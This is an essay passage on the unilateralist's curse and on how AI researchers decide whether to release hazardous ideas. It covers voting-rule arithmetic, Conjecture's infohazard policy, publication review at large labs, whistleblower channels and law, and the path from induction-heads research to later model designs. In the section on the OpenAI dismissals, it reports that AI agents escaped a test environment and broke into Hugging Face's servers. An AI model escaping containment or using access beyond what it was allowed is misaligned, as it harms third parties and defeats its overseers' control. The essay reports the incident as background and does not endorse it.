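In general, the probability that at least one person discloses the idea is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ, where V is the idea's true value, N is the number of people, and F(x) is the chance that an error is below x. This probability approaches 1 as N grows. Krueger's respondent imagined thirty people dropping a weapons trick. If the trick had a value of −1, the chance that all thirty would keep quiet is 0.6 percent. If it had a value of −3, the chance is 96 percent. It is plausible that all thirty would keep quiet only when the harm is obvious to nearly everyone, and people rarely need advice about such cases.

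The five people do much better if they confer. If they decide by majority vote, they release the result only if at least three of them are wrong, which happens 3 percent of the time. If they average their estimates, their errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 1/√5, or 0.45. They then release the result only if the average is wrong by more than 2.2 of its own standard deviations, which happens 1.3 percent of the time.

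The curse arises only if other people could release the same thing. If Krueger was the only person with his idea, he had a 16 percent chance of wrongly releasing a result worth −1. Consulting four equally good judges would still have cut that chance to 1.3 percent.

If others do have the idea, they need to consult people too. Suppose fifteen people have the same harmful result. If each decides alone, the chance that somebody releases it is 93 percent. If they belong to three organisations of five that each decide by majority vote, the chance is 9 percent. With twenty such organisations it rises to 47 percent, so consultation inside organisations does not remove the unilateralist's curse from a large field.

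### Whether an adviser should have a veto

Now suppose the result has a value of +1, and all five people must agree before anyone releases it. The chance that at least one of them wrongly objects is 58 percent. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem with the sign reversed. Their example is the Norse goddess Hel, who promised to free the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed there.

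Zack M. Davis applied the point to online forums in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (2020). He had seen people cite the curse to justify censorship, and suspected that some of them were protecting a group's power. He argued that if any one member of a forum's board of pre-readers can stop a post, the most pessimistic member decides whether it gets published. A commenter replied that the pre-readers and the author could vote instead.

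Different voting rules give different mixes of the two errors:

| Rule | Chance of releasing a result worth −1 | Chance of withholding a result worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five can release it | 58% | 0.01% |
| Three of five must agree | 3% | 3% |
| Four of five must agree | 0.3% | 18% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |
| The average of five estimates must be positive | 1.3% | 1.3% |

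A stricter rule makes sense if a wrongful release does much more harm than a wrongful silence. If good and bad results are equally common and the error rates stay as they are in the table, requiring four votes instead of three is worthwhile once a wrongful release is about five times as harmful. Requiring five votes instead of four, which gives everybody a veto, is worthwhile only once it is about 150 times as harmful. Someone who thinks a result could bring forward a global catastrophe might accept that ratio, but it is hard to defend for an ordinary idea.

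Discoverers often follow one of these rules without noticing. Dropping an idea as soon as anybody objects gives every adviser a veto, while asking around until an adviser approves recreates the unilateralist's curse, even if nobody else has had the idea.

Withholding information unnecessarily can do harm. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes researchers who reported in 2013 that they had found a new type of botulinum toxin which existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin was available, but this also limited how many groups could work on one. When other laboratories later received strains of the bacterium, their findings contradicted the original report on both the sequence and the antitoxins. The secrecy had made it harder to discover that the toxin was less dangerous than it had seemed.

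### Advisers who think alike

All these figures hold only if people make independent mistakes. Advisers who work in the same office, or who learned about AI risk from the same few essays, will share some mistakes. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5, the average of five estimates is wrong about 10 percent of the time instead of 1.3 percent.

This happens because each person's error has a part that everyone shares and a private part, each with a variance of 0.5. Averaging over five people cuts the variance of the private part to 0.1 but doesn't change the shared part, so the total variance is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.77. Adding more advisers barely helps, because even an unlimited number of them would be wrong 8 percent of the time. Two people with independent errors do as well as that unlimited group, and three are wrong only 4 percent of the time.

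The correlation also makes the curse milder. If any one of the five can release the result, the chance that somebody does falls from 58 percent to 41 percent. The figure of 0.5 is only an illustration, but it suggests that a discoverer should look for two or three advisers with different backgrounds before looking for a fourth or fifth, and should ask each for an opinion before telling them what the others think. Each additional adviser could also leak the idea, which is another reason to stop at a few.

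A commenter on David Hornbein's 2020 essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argued that if 90 percent of a population takes its opinions from one guru, its agreement looks like a consensus but is worth no more than the guru's own view. The commenter cited Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting and becomes more confident when forecasters who don't usually agree reach the same answer. The commenter's advice was to "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," meaning that people need to form their own views even if they intend to act as a group.

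Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, describes a case where this kind of consultation seems to have worked. His group had worked out how to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to build a gene drive, which spreads an engineered change through a wild population. Before publishing the details, they consulted experts from various fields, who agreed that it would be difficult to misuse. A gene drive spreads slowly over generations, sequencing detects it easily, and a later drive can overwrite it. The group then published and stressed the need for laboratory safeguards.

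He contrasts this with the team that assembled the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from commercial DNA. He argues that if other experts had known of the plan, they could have suggested safer ways to get the same benefits, such as assembling a virus of similar size that has no especially deadly relative. The voting model lets advisers say only yes or no, so it leaves out the chance that they will find an option the discoverer had not considered.

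The model also leaves out people's tendency to favour their own ideas. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning for AI systems that might be able to suffer, describes this tendency. In one of its examples, ten organisations each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a harmful campaign, so the chance that none of them launches it is only about 35 percent. If criticism from inside and outside cuts each organisation's error rate to 3 percent, that chance rises to about 74 percent, even though each organisation still makes its own final decision.

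### People who cannot confer

People who have the same idea often have no way to find one another, and telling others about it may be the act in dispute. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain a chain reaction and produce an enormous explosion, and vowed to tell no one. When war broke out he changed his mind and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this started Britain's atomic bomb project.

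They therefore propose a broader *principle of conformity*. When any one of several people who all want the common good could take or block an action, each should become less willing to do so alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. Sharing information and reasoning is one way to comply, but they also suggest methods that need little or no discussion.

One is to set a higher bar for release. A discoverer asks what the result is likely to be worth given that everyone else who could release it has chosen not to. If values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and everyone follows the same rule, the best bar is 0.54 when two people could release the result and 1 when four could. Four people with a bar of 1 would release a result worth −1 only 9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if their bar were zero. They would still, 94 percent of the time, release a result worth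 +1. The rule works well without any conversation, but the discoverer must estimate both the idea's value and how many other people have it, and Krueger could estimate neither.

Another method is to defer to someone. If one of the five people has sole authority, the chance of a wrongful release falls from 58 percent to 16 percent, even if the others chose that person arbitrarily. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of letting the tallest person decide, but they prefer existing institutions, a majority vote or, if no vote is possible, a guess at how one would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could settle the safety questions together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines. Members of such a group can still disagree with its decision,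 under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought".

It is less clear who should get a vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among only those able to act may be skewed, since some people who thought the action was a bad idea never prepared for it and so are unable to take it. This problem is acute in AI, because many of the people best able to develop an idea like Krueger's have chosen careers in making AI more capable. A panel of them would probably lean towards release.

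### Objections to conformity

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that the unilateralist's curse affects only people who don't consider what others' silence implies. Suppose fifteen people could each publish the same paper, which is equally likely to be good or bad, and each independently forms an impression of it that is right 75 percent of the time. If they all follow their impressions and the paper is bad, somebody will publish it 99 percent of the time.

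A rational person notices that their decision matters only if the other fourteen stay silent. If those fourteen are silent because they thought the paper was bad, it probably is bad, and the fifteenth person should keep quiet too. But if everyone reasons this way, they all stay silent whatever they think. Their silence then carries no information, and each person has only their own impression to rely on. This reasoning becomes consistent when everyone with a favourable impression publishes with a probability of about 15 percent.

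At that point, the group publishes a bad paper 43 percent of the time and withholds a good one 18 percent of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time. The objection is correct, but it strengthens the case for asking others, and the essay itself recommends collaboration.

Real people do seem to act too readily. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including scenario studies with AI researchers, doctors and elected policymakers. Participants often went ahead when the expected gain was slight, even though others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which made them less prone to act too readily when only a few people could act and knew that the stakes were high. A lone discoverer who is already frightened of an idea may be in a similar position, so may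 need less extra caution than the model implies.

Hornbein objected that acting alone had historically been mostly good for the world, and named Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler among his examples. He argued that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that a general principle of conformity would add to it. He accepted that weapons technology calls for caution, but wanted people who oppose an action to argue from specific harms. Bostrom and colleagues had conceded much of this, noting that Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among colleagues with access to them. But they suggested that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority.

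An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), took that reply further. It warned that if people are still too deferential, removing only the curse could make things worse. Nanda's complaint that newcomers to alignment overthink the harms of publishing suggests that beginners, at least, are biased towards silence. A higher bar for publishing would make them more timid still, whereas an adviser can tell them to go ahead. Consultation is therefore safer advice than general caution for someone who doesn't know which way they are biased.

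In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepted the argument but thought that institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch the dangers. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and that future AI would fit all three categories, though the AI of 2016 did not. A forum post about an AI idea goes through no equivalent of a clinical trial before people read it, so any checking has to happen before the author posts it.

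## Standing reviewers and formal procedures

Krueger was able to ask a friend about his idea. Someone with better connections might have sent it to three specialists, and someone with none might have posted it. Some researchers think the outcome should not depend on whom the discoverer knows. They want a reviewer whom people can find without an introduction and who follows rules set before the idea arises. A few organisations have set up something like this for their own staff. People have proposed several such services for everyone else, but only one clearly began operating.

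### Conjecture's policy

Conjecture, the company where Millidge worked, published its internal infohazard policy in 2022. Researchers had debated hazardous ideas at length, but very few had written rules an employee could follow. Conjecture hoped other organisations would adopt a similar policy, since two groups can talk more freely when each knows how the other handles secrets.

Conjecture's policy covers only information that would help make AI systems more capable, not information that would merely embarrass the company. Conjecture gave five examples. Three are code that trains neural networks faster, a new technique for doing so, and a specific theory that leads to such a technique. In the other two, employees must not let outsiders learn that Conjecture has used a published technique to speed up training, or even that it is interested in doing so. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard,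 because a rival would benefit from knowing which published technique a serious team had picked.

Every project gets one of three levels:

- **Secret:** only specific people may know, and their names are on a written list.
- **Private:** the information may circulate within certain groups, for example everyone at Conjecture and at Redwood Research.
- **Public:** anyone may know, though employees should still use some discretion.

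Conjecture preferred to classify whole projects, because individual ideas are hard to track and many secrets are harder to keep than one. It accepted that this would also restrict some harmless material.

Each secret or private project has an access document, which lists who knows about it and which facts they may discuss more widely. Conjecture admitted that the list is a small security risk, but without it nobody can be sure whom they may talk to. A member who wants to bring in someone new first asks the project leader and then gives the other members a chance to object. By default, members share information orally rather than in writing.

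An infohazard coordinator has access to every secret and private project. At Conjecture, the coordinator was the chief executive, Connor Leahy, with three named successors in case he was unavailable. His role was to discuss doubtful cases, set standards, and keep track of what the company was working on and what it was deliberately avoiding. If Conjecture worked with another organisation on a secret project, that organisation's coordinator would also have access.

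Under Conjecture's rules, anyone can ask for a project to be made secret, and the coordinator has to agree unless he can show that the case is too complicated to accept at once. Conjecture wanted any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities to start out secret.

Making a project less secret is much harder. Every member and the coordinator must agree to move it from secret to private. Every member must agree again to make it public, and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company must approve. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano, Wentworth and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, as outside reviewers, and was still contacting candidates when it published the policy.

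One of the policy's worked examples is close to Krueger's situation. An employee on a public project has an idea for experiments but worries that they might improve capabilities. Conjecture suggests talking privately to the project leader or the coordinator, who can set up a secret project to find out how hazardous the idea is. If it is safe, the work can become public. If the employee thinks a gain in capabilities is very unlikely and the idea would help alignment, they can discuss it without treating it as secret. The policy gave Conjecture's employees someone to ask and a way to test an idea without publishing it, both of which Krueger lacked.

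### How strict the rules were

The voting model used for the unilateralist's curse gives a rough idea of how much Conjecture's rules would hold back. Suppose both members of a secret project and the coordinator must approve its release, and then at least four of five outside reviewers must approve it too. If everyone judges independently, with the same errors as before, a harmful result worth −1 is released about once in 90,000 cases, and a good result worth +1 is released only 49 percent of the time.

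With nine members instead of two, the good result is released 15 percent of the time. One commenter on Conjecture's policy pointed out the same problem without the arithmetic, saying that the more people at the company know a secret, the harder it becomes to share it with everyone else there. Colleagues tend to agree with one another, so the true figures for good results would be higher, but rules this strict still rest on the assumption that wrongly releasing a result is vastly worse than wrongly withholding one. Conjecture said that its policy leaned conservative because a leak could contribute to a catastrophe.

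A commenter from Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, was more worried about delay. Lightcone assumes that all outside parties will be too slow, and the commenter expected a consultation planned for days to take months. One remedy was to have the outside reviewers promise to vote within, say, a month. The commenter also disliked requiring everyone's consent, and preferred that one person be responsible for each decision, perhaps with a way for several colleagues together to block it.

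The commenter pointed out that if Leahy alone knew every secret, he would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with, and suggested that at least two people should know everything. A busy coordinator could also delay every team waiting for permission to talk to someone. The commenter proposed deadlines: a same-day answer on whether a private project could be shared with a particular person, two days for adding somebody to a secret project, and five working days for an opinion on changing a project's level.

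The coordinator had disciplinary power as well. Conjecture would dismiss anyone who leaked deliberately, and the coordinator would decide whether a leak was deliberate. If he was the suspect, his first successor would judge the case, perhaps with outside help. The policy promised leniency for honest mistakes. This was necessary because employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to report that they have said too much.

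Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter. A commenter asked for an update after six months, and noted that secrecy might make one difficult to write. Conjecture does not seem to have published one, so outsiders cannot tell whether the panel of reviewers ever formed or whether any project moved from secret to public. Millidge's 2023 essay is the closest thing to an assessment by someone who had worked under the policy. Conjecture had written that access to a secret was "by no means a sign of social status", but Millidge described the opposite. His essay is about the wider safety community, so it is weak evidence about this policy, but it suggests that people will treat secrets as a privilege even if a policy says they aren't one.

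### Review at the largest companies

Much less is known about how the largest AI companies decide what to publish. Anthropic has said that it regards no area of research as automatically safe to publish. It says it weighs each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and has a formal infohazard review for difficult cases. In a 2023 safety statement, it said it generally does not publish work aimed at making AI systems better at any sort of task. It has said little about who carries out the review, what counts as a difficult case, or how often reviewers reject a release.

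OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training method and data, citing both competition and safety.

For years, Google DeepMind published more freely than most companies. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that it had tightened its rules. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and authors often had to persuade several staff members that a paper should come out. The researchers said the main purpose was to keep rivals from benefiting. The company replied that its changes preserved its teams' ability to publish.

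Commercial secrecy and secrecy for the sake of safety often lead to the same decision. A company that finds a way to halve the cost of training has both reasons not to publish it, but will still use the method itself. A discoverer who fears that an idea will speed up AI gains little from a review that keeps the idea from competitors but passes it to the product team. Commercial reasons can also block a paper that would help everyone's safety research. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, a forum post from September 2022, describes a hypothetical employee who finds a result that matters for alignment. The company won't pursue the result because it doesn't improve capabilities, and won't release it because it might reveal future products.

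### A private hub for outsiders

That post, *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, proposed a central place where researchers from any organisation or none could send work that was not obviously safe to publish. Its main example is an independent researcher who finds a simple trick that makes models generalise much better. With it, a small model trained on a home workstation beats one of the best commercial models of the time. The trick might help alignment and would certainly help capabilities. The researcher has no trusted contacts and wonders whether to send Yudkowsky an email made up mostly of the letter A. This seems to be an earlier version of Krueger's option of writing to MIRI in capital letters.

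In another, more ordinary example, a researcher wants to start an alignment project on an obscure topic that touches on capabilities, but cannot find any related work. Perhaps nobody has tried it, or those who have are keeping quiet. Asking in public would draw attention to the topic, and a researcher without contacts has nobody to ask in private.

The hub would have let anyone submit a question, paper or dataset. Reading submissions would have required explicit approval, and only a handful of people could have seen the most sensitive material. Contracts would have bound them to secrecy so that companies could take part. Because submitters could not see what others had sent in, some readers would have had to monitor submissions and offer guidance, such as telling two researchers that they were working on the same thing or telling one that the idea was old.

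The author then consulted about a dozen people in the field. Most thought the hub might be useful if it took off, but it did not solve a problem any of them had. None was enthusiastic about doing the reading and connecting. The author also came to expect that employees of large organisations would submit only what they would have published anyway. Running the hub would therefore mean paying highly trusted, well-informed people to coordinate research instead of doing it, which the author thought questionable.

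A dozen people is a small sample, and they may have been the wrong people to ask about demand, since researchers with enough standing to run such a hub already have colleagues they can confide in. A commenter argued that the hub was meant to solve a problem for the whole field and should not be judged by whether it solved any individual's. This commenter preferred a single shared workspace without fine-grained permissions, which would need less staff, and could not imagine it going unused. But a workspace open to all members would remove the costly part of the hub that a lone discoverer needed, an expert who reads a stranger's idea and replies.

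One newcomer to the discussion wanted feedback mainly to avoid wasting time on useless directions, and asked what to do in the meantime. The author advised them to ask publicly about anything safe or already well known, to consider not working on questionable topics at all, and to get to know people through training programmes, grants or polite private messages. The author also suggested a register of people willing to answer occasional questions. All of this would help, but getting feedback on anything dangerous would still depend on knowing the right people.

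### A network and a form

Nate Soares proposed a different solution in 2023, when he argued that interpretability research should become less public if it began to yield large gains in capabilities. He wanted a community whose members would work in different organisations, share results only with each other, and promise not to use what they learned to push capabilities forward. This would spare researchers some of the isolation of MIRI's closed programme, but Soares did not say who would admit members or how anyone would enforce the promise. It remained a proposal, and it would have suited established researchers better than someone like Krueger, who would have had to earn admission before he could ask his question.

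For a while, people could also report a potentially hazardous AI idea through an online form run by the effective altruism movement's community health team. A LessWrong user had found a capabilities paper that seemed alarming, in a group whose members would not hesitate to use it, and asked what to do. One respondent said that an organisation was being set up for such cases. Until it was ready, the user should write to the community health team and mark the message for the "AGI risk landscape watch team". The respondent knew the people involved and vouched for them. Others suggested telling a trusted confidant, posting the paper on LessWrong, or emailing Anthropic and then a series of friendly researchers until one seemed to understand it.

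The user later added that the paper had turned out to be minor, but that the approach still looked promising. There is almost no public record of the watch team. It published no figures on how many people wrote to it, and there is no sign that it still takes questions in late 2026 or that the planned organisation ever opened under that name.

### Third Opinion

The service that did open, Third Opinion, was for employees of AI companies. OAISIS, a nonprofit in Berlin, launched it in December 2024. The launch announcement, OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024), described it as a way to get independent expert advice without giving away confidential information. OAISIS has since become the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI).

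An employee sends a question through Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from. The question must not contain confidential details or anything that identifies the sender or the company. The staff help refine it, look for suitable experts, and pass it on once they agree to keep it confidential. The answers come back the same way, and the employee can ask follow-up questions. According to AIWI's *Third Opinion*, this can take several weeks. The staff delete everything after 21 days of inactivity. *Launching Third Opinion* adds that the service is free, and warns that a court could in some circumstances force the organisation to hand over conversations it has not deleted.

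AIWI illustrates the method with an invented employee, Tom, who is not sure whether his company is wrong not to publish the tests it runs on its models. Asking "Should my lab publish their model evals?" would get him a vague answer, so AIWI's staff help him ask instead when any company should publish such tests and what leading companies have done. Experts can answer these questions without knowing where Tom works, and he can apply the answers himself.

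This works because Tom can ask what good conduct is without describing his company's. It would work much less well for an idea hazard like Krueger's, which an expert cannot judge without hearing the idea. Krueger also would not have qualified, because Third Opinion asks people to confirm that their question reflects a concern about their own organisation acting against the public interest, and he had no organisation. But AIWI invites people who are unsure whether they qualify to submit their question.

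AIWI's confidentiality terms also suit questions about misconduct better than questions about inventions. Experts may not reveal the question or say that they received it, but they may let it inform their own research and publications. AIWI says it could hardly ask for more, since a real expert has probably been working on something similar already. This permission does no harm when the question is about a company's exit agreements, but if the question contains a way of making AI more capable, the expert is free to build on it.

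AIWI was still offering Third Opinion in July 2026, as the first step for employees who might later need a lawyer. It has not published how many questions it has handled. AIWI (2026) found sixteen cases in twelve months in which insiders instead raised concerns about AI safety anonymously through journalists. Those insiders had mostly decided that something was wrong, so the count is little help in estimating how many others would like advice first.

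### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees have a reason to want anonymity that Krueger did not have. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and the two sides disagree about why.

The dispute came after a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says that the company objected to how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he says that he was told this only verbally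 and that nobody told him what he had said wrong, or when.

Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it. In a joint letter, the three said their abrupt dismissal was making colleagues afraid to speak.

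OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It told NPR that each of the three people dismissed had broken the rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo strongly endorsed their recommendations, which included continued access for outside evaluators. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has not publicly described the sensitive information involved.

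Three weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported on the investigation, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises its account. OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had disagreed with Leake and argued that safety researchers should keep publishing. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Some of the researchers had set messages to disappear. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. The researchers deny breaking any rules.

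Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the messages. A company has a legitimate interest in keeping its designs secret, and someone who worries about capabilities should share that interest. People who care about privacy often use disappearing messages, but these also destroy the evidence that would clear an innocent sender. Korbak's official role required him to talk to outsiders, and the researchers say in their letter that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. If their account is right, the official role and the redactions were not enough to protect them. OpenAI's account, if correct, would mean that an employee who is allowed to discuss one subject with an outside adviser can still lose their job for discussing another.

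In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He disputed the allegation and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Advocates of consultation recommend roughly this kind of sharing.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws could in principle protect an employee who asks for advice, depending on how a law defines the people it covers, what they may disclose, what they may do, and the channels they may use. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) treats these under separate headings. California and the European Union have both written protections for people who report problems in AI, but neither extends them to employees who ask an outsider for technical advice.

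California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful AI models from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks for disclosing a serious problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The disclosure must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague authorized to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for disclosures.

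An employee who asks a manager about a danger may well be protected if they have reasonable cause for concern and include the facts in the question, but one who asks Greenblatt or a university professor is not, because neither is on the list. Requiring reasonable cause may also leave the people who most need a second opinion with the weakest claim to protection, since people often seek advice because they do not yet know whether what they have seen is dangerous.

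California's general whistleblower statute covers more employees. But LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that it protects only disclosures about violations of the law. Having a hazardous idea is not illegal, and publishing one usually isn't either.

The EU's AI Office has run an online channel since November 2025 for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report a breach they learned of through their work, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the report is true. It covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive also requires member states to make free, independent advice available on procedures and legal protection, but this advice doesn't cover whether a training method is new or dangerous.

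A proposed US federal law would go further than California's general statute. According to LawAI, it would protect disclosures about a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even where no law has been broken. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. Protection under the proposal would still depend on the employee being able to describe a danger, so it would do little for someone who wants an outsider's help in finding out whether a danger exists.

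## Whether one withheld idea makes a difference

Staying silent about an idea and putting it through formal review both have drawbacks, which are worth accepting only if a single idea can change how fast AI advances. Wentworth's "Nobody Cares" model implies that it rarely can. People who disagree usually point to two pieces of safety research. One is RLHF, and the other is a discovery about how language models copy patterns, which other researchers then used to design new kinds of model.

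### Induction heads

In March 2022, researchers at Anthropic published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues), a study of the inner workings of Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all chatbots. A Transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has components called attention heads that pick out relevant earlier tokens. The researchers called some of these induction heads. If a text contained "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, an induction head located the first "Harry" and copied the token after it, making "Potter" a likelier continuation. The researchers argued that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt.

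The paper didn't explain how to build a better model, but nine months later Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used it to design one in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. They wanted an alternative to attention, which compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models avoid this by carrying forward a fixed-size summary of the earlier text, but they predicted text noticeably worse than Transformers, and it wasn't clear why.

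Fu and colleagues based a test on the work on induction heads. They gave small models a string of thirty symbols in which a special mark appeared twice, and the model had to supply the symbol that had followed the mark the first time. Attention solved this perfectly, while two existing state space models scored 36 and 7 percent, where guessing scores 5. A second test, associative recall, came from older research and required the model to remember several pairs of letters and numbers. The same two state space models scored 86 and 78 percent on it, so their weakness would have looked milder without the induction test.

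Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models could not remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens in different places. They designed a layer, H3, to do both. One part keeps the last few tokens in a short queue, and another can hold a value for the rest of the text. The layer multiplies these together with the current input, so it stores or releases a value only when the right token appears. H3 scored 100 percent on the induction test. On ordinary web text its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a Transformer of the same size and 24.0 or more for the older state space models.

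Two months later, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3, again using tests chosen from research on the inner workings of models. The new design matched a small Transformer's perplexity with 20 percent less computation.

These two papers alarmed some safety researchers and helped prompt Hobbhahn and Chan's piece on whether to publish such work. Nanda, who co-authored the induction-heads paper, has cited it as an example of the direct effect on capabilities that does concern him.

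The case looks more like Byrnes's rocket builder than Wentworth's indifferent practitioners. Fu and Dao already knew that state space models were missing something and were trying to find out what. They also helped write *Hyena Hierarchy*, so only a few people had to learn of the finding for both papers to be written.

### The part of H3 that lasted

H3 did not last as a complete design, and its own results may explain why. When Fu and colleagues kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest, perplexity fell to 19.6, better than the Transformer's. But an older state space design with the same two attention layers reached 19.8, so most of the advantage of H3's special parts disappeared once a little attention was available for recall.

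In a 2023 forum discussion of H3, one safety researcher wrote that no advance inspired by interpretability had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. He cited the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat designs built on human insight. His judgment was reasonable at the time, but the short queue has since made it doubtful.

This part, which engineers call a short convolution, adds to each token a weighted mix of the few tokens before it. Gu and Dao (the same Dao) simplified H3's design into a new one in *Mamba* (2023), using the induction test as a guide. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, traces the short convolutions in Mamba and in a later design, Gated DeltaNet, back to H3.

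Large commercial models now use Gated DeltaNet or methods derived from it. The Chinese company Alibaba uses it in its main Qwen series, according to Sebastian Raschka's *Hybrid attention*. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) extended it into Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) names as one of two main ingredients of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Each layer that uses Kimi Delta Attention includes a short convolution, according to vLLM (2026), an open-source project that makes software for running models.

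The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro has 69 of these layers out of 93, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that it was the best model anyone could download, about three months behind the best closed ones. The line of descent from H3 to Kimi runs through Gated DeltaNet and is partly an inference. The leading American companies keep their designs private, so outsiders cannot tell whether they use anything similar.

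An idea can be present in a strong model without having made it strong. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models, with up to 8 billion parameters each, partly to find out how much short convolutions help. Adding an improved form at four points in every layer of a Transformer, along with changing how the model tracks word order, let the largest model reach the same score on a broad knowledge test with about 30 percent less training text. Not all of that gain is due to H3, because it had a cruder version in one place.

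The improvement had been barely detectable in smaller experiments, at the scale most university groups can afford. Someone who tested the idea carefully at that scale could have concluded that it did nothing.

Allen-Zhu also found that the ability Fu and colleagues wanted is still mostly missing from models without attention. He gave models a few sentences stating people's birth years, mixed with 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, then asked for one of the years. The best 8-billion-parameter model without attention was right 68 percent of the time, and the Transformers were right more than 97 percent of the time. Kimi still uses a form of attention in about a quarter of its layers. The convolution is still used because it mixes neighbouring tokens with little computation, but the induction test was meant to measure more than that mixing.

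Finding the idea also did not require induction heads. *Primer* (2021), published by Google researchers fifteen months before H3, describes an automated search for better versions of the Transformer. One of the two most reliable changes the search found was a short convolution inside attention. Even specialists missed *Primer*. An earlier part of Allen-Zhu's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), credits H3 and Mamba for the idea and adds that *Primer* came to light only after that paper's first release.

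Even if Anthropic had kept induction heads secret, the convolution would have been in the literature. But the later designs took it from H3, which suggests that people may not use a published idea until somebody gives them a reason to. A discoverer who wants to know how long secrecy would delay others should ask when they would start using the idea, which can be well after somebody first has it.

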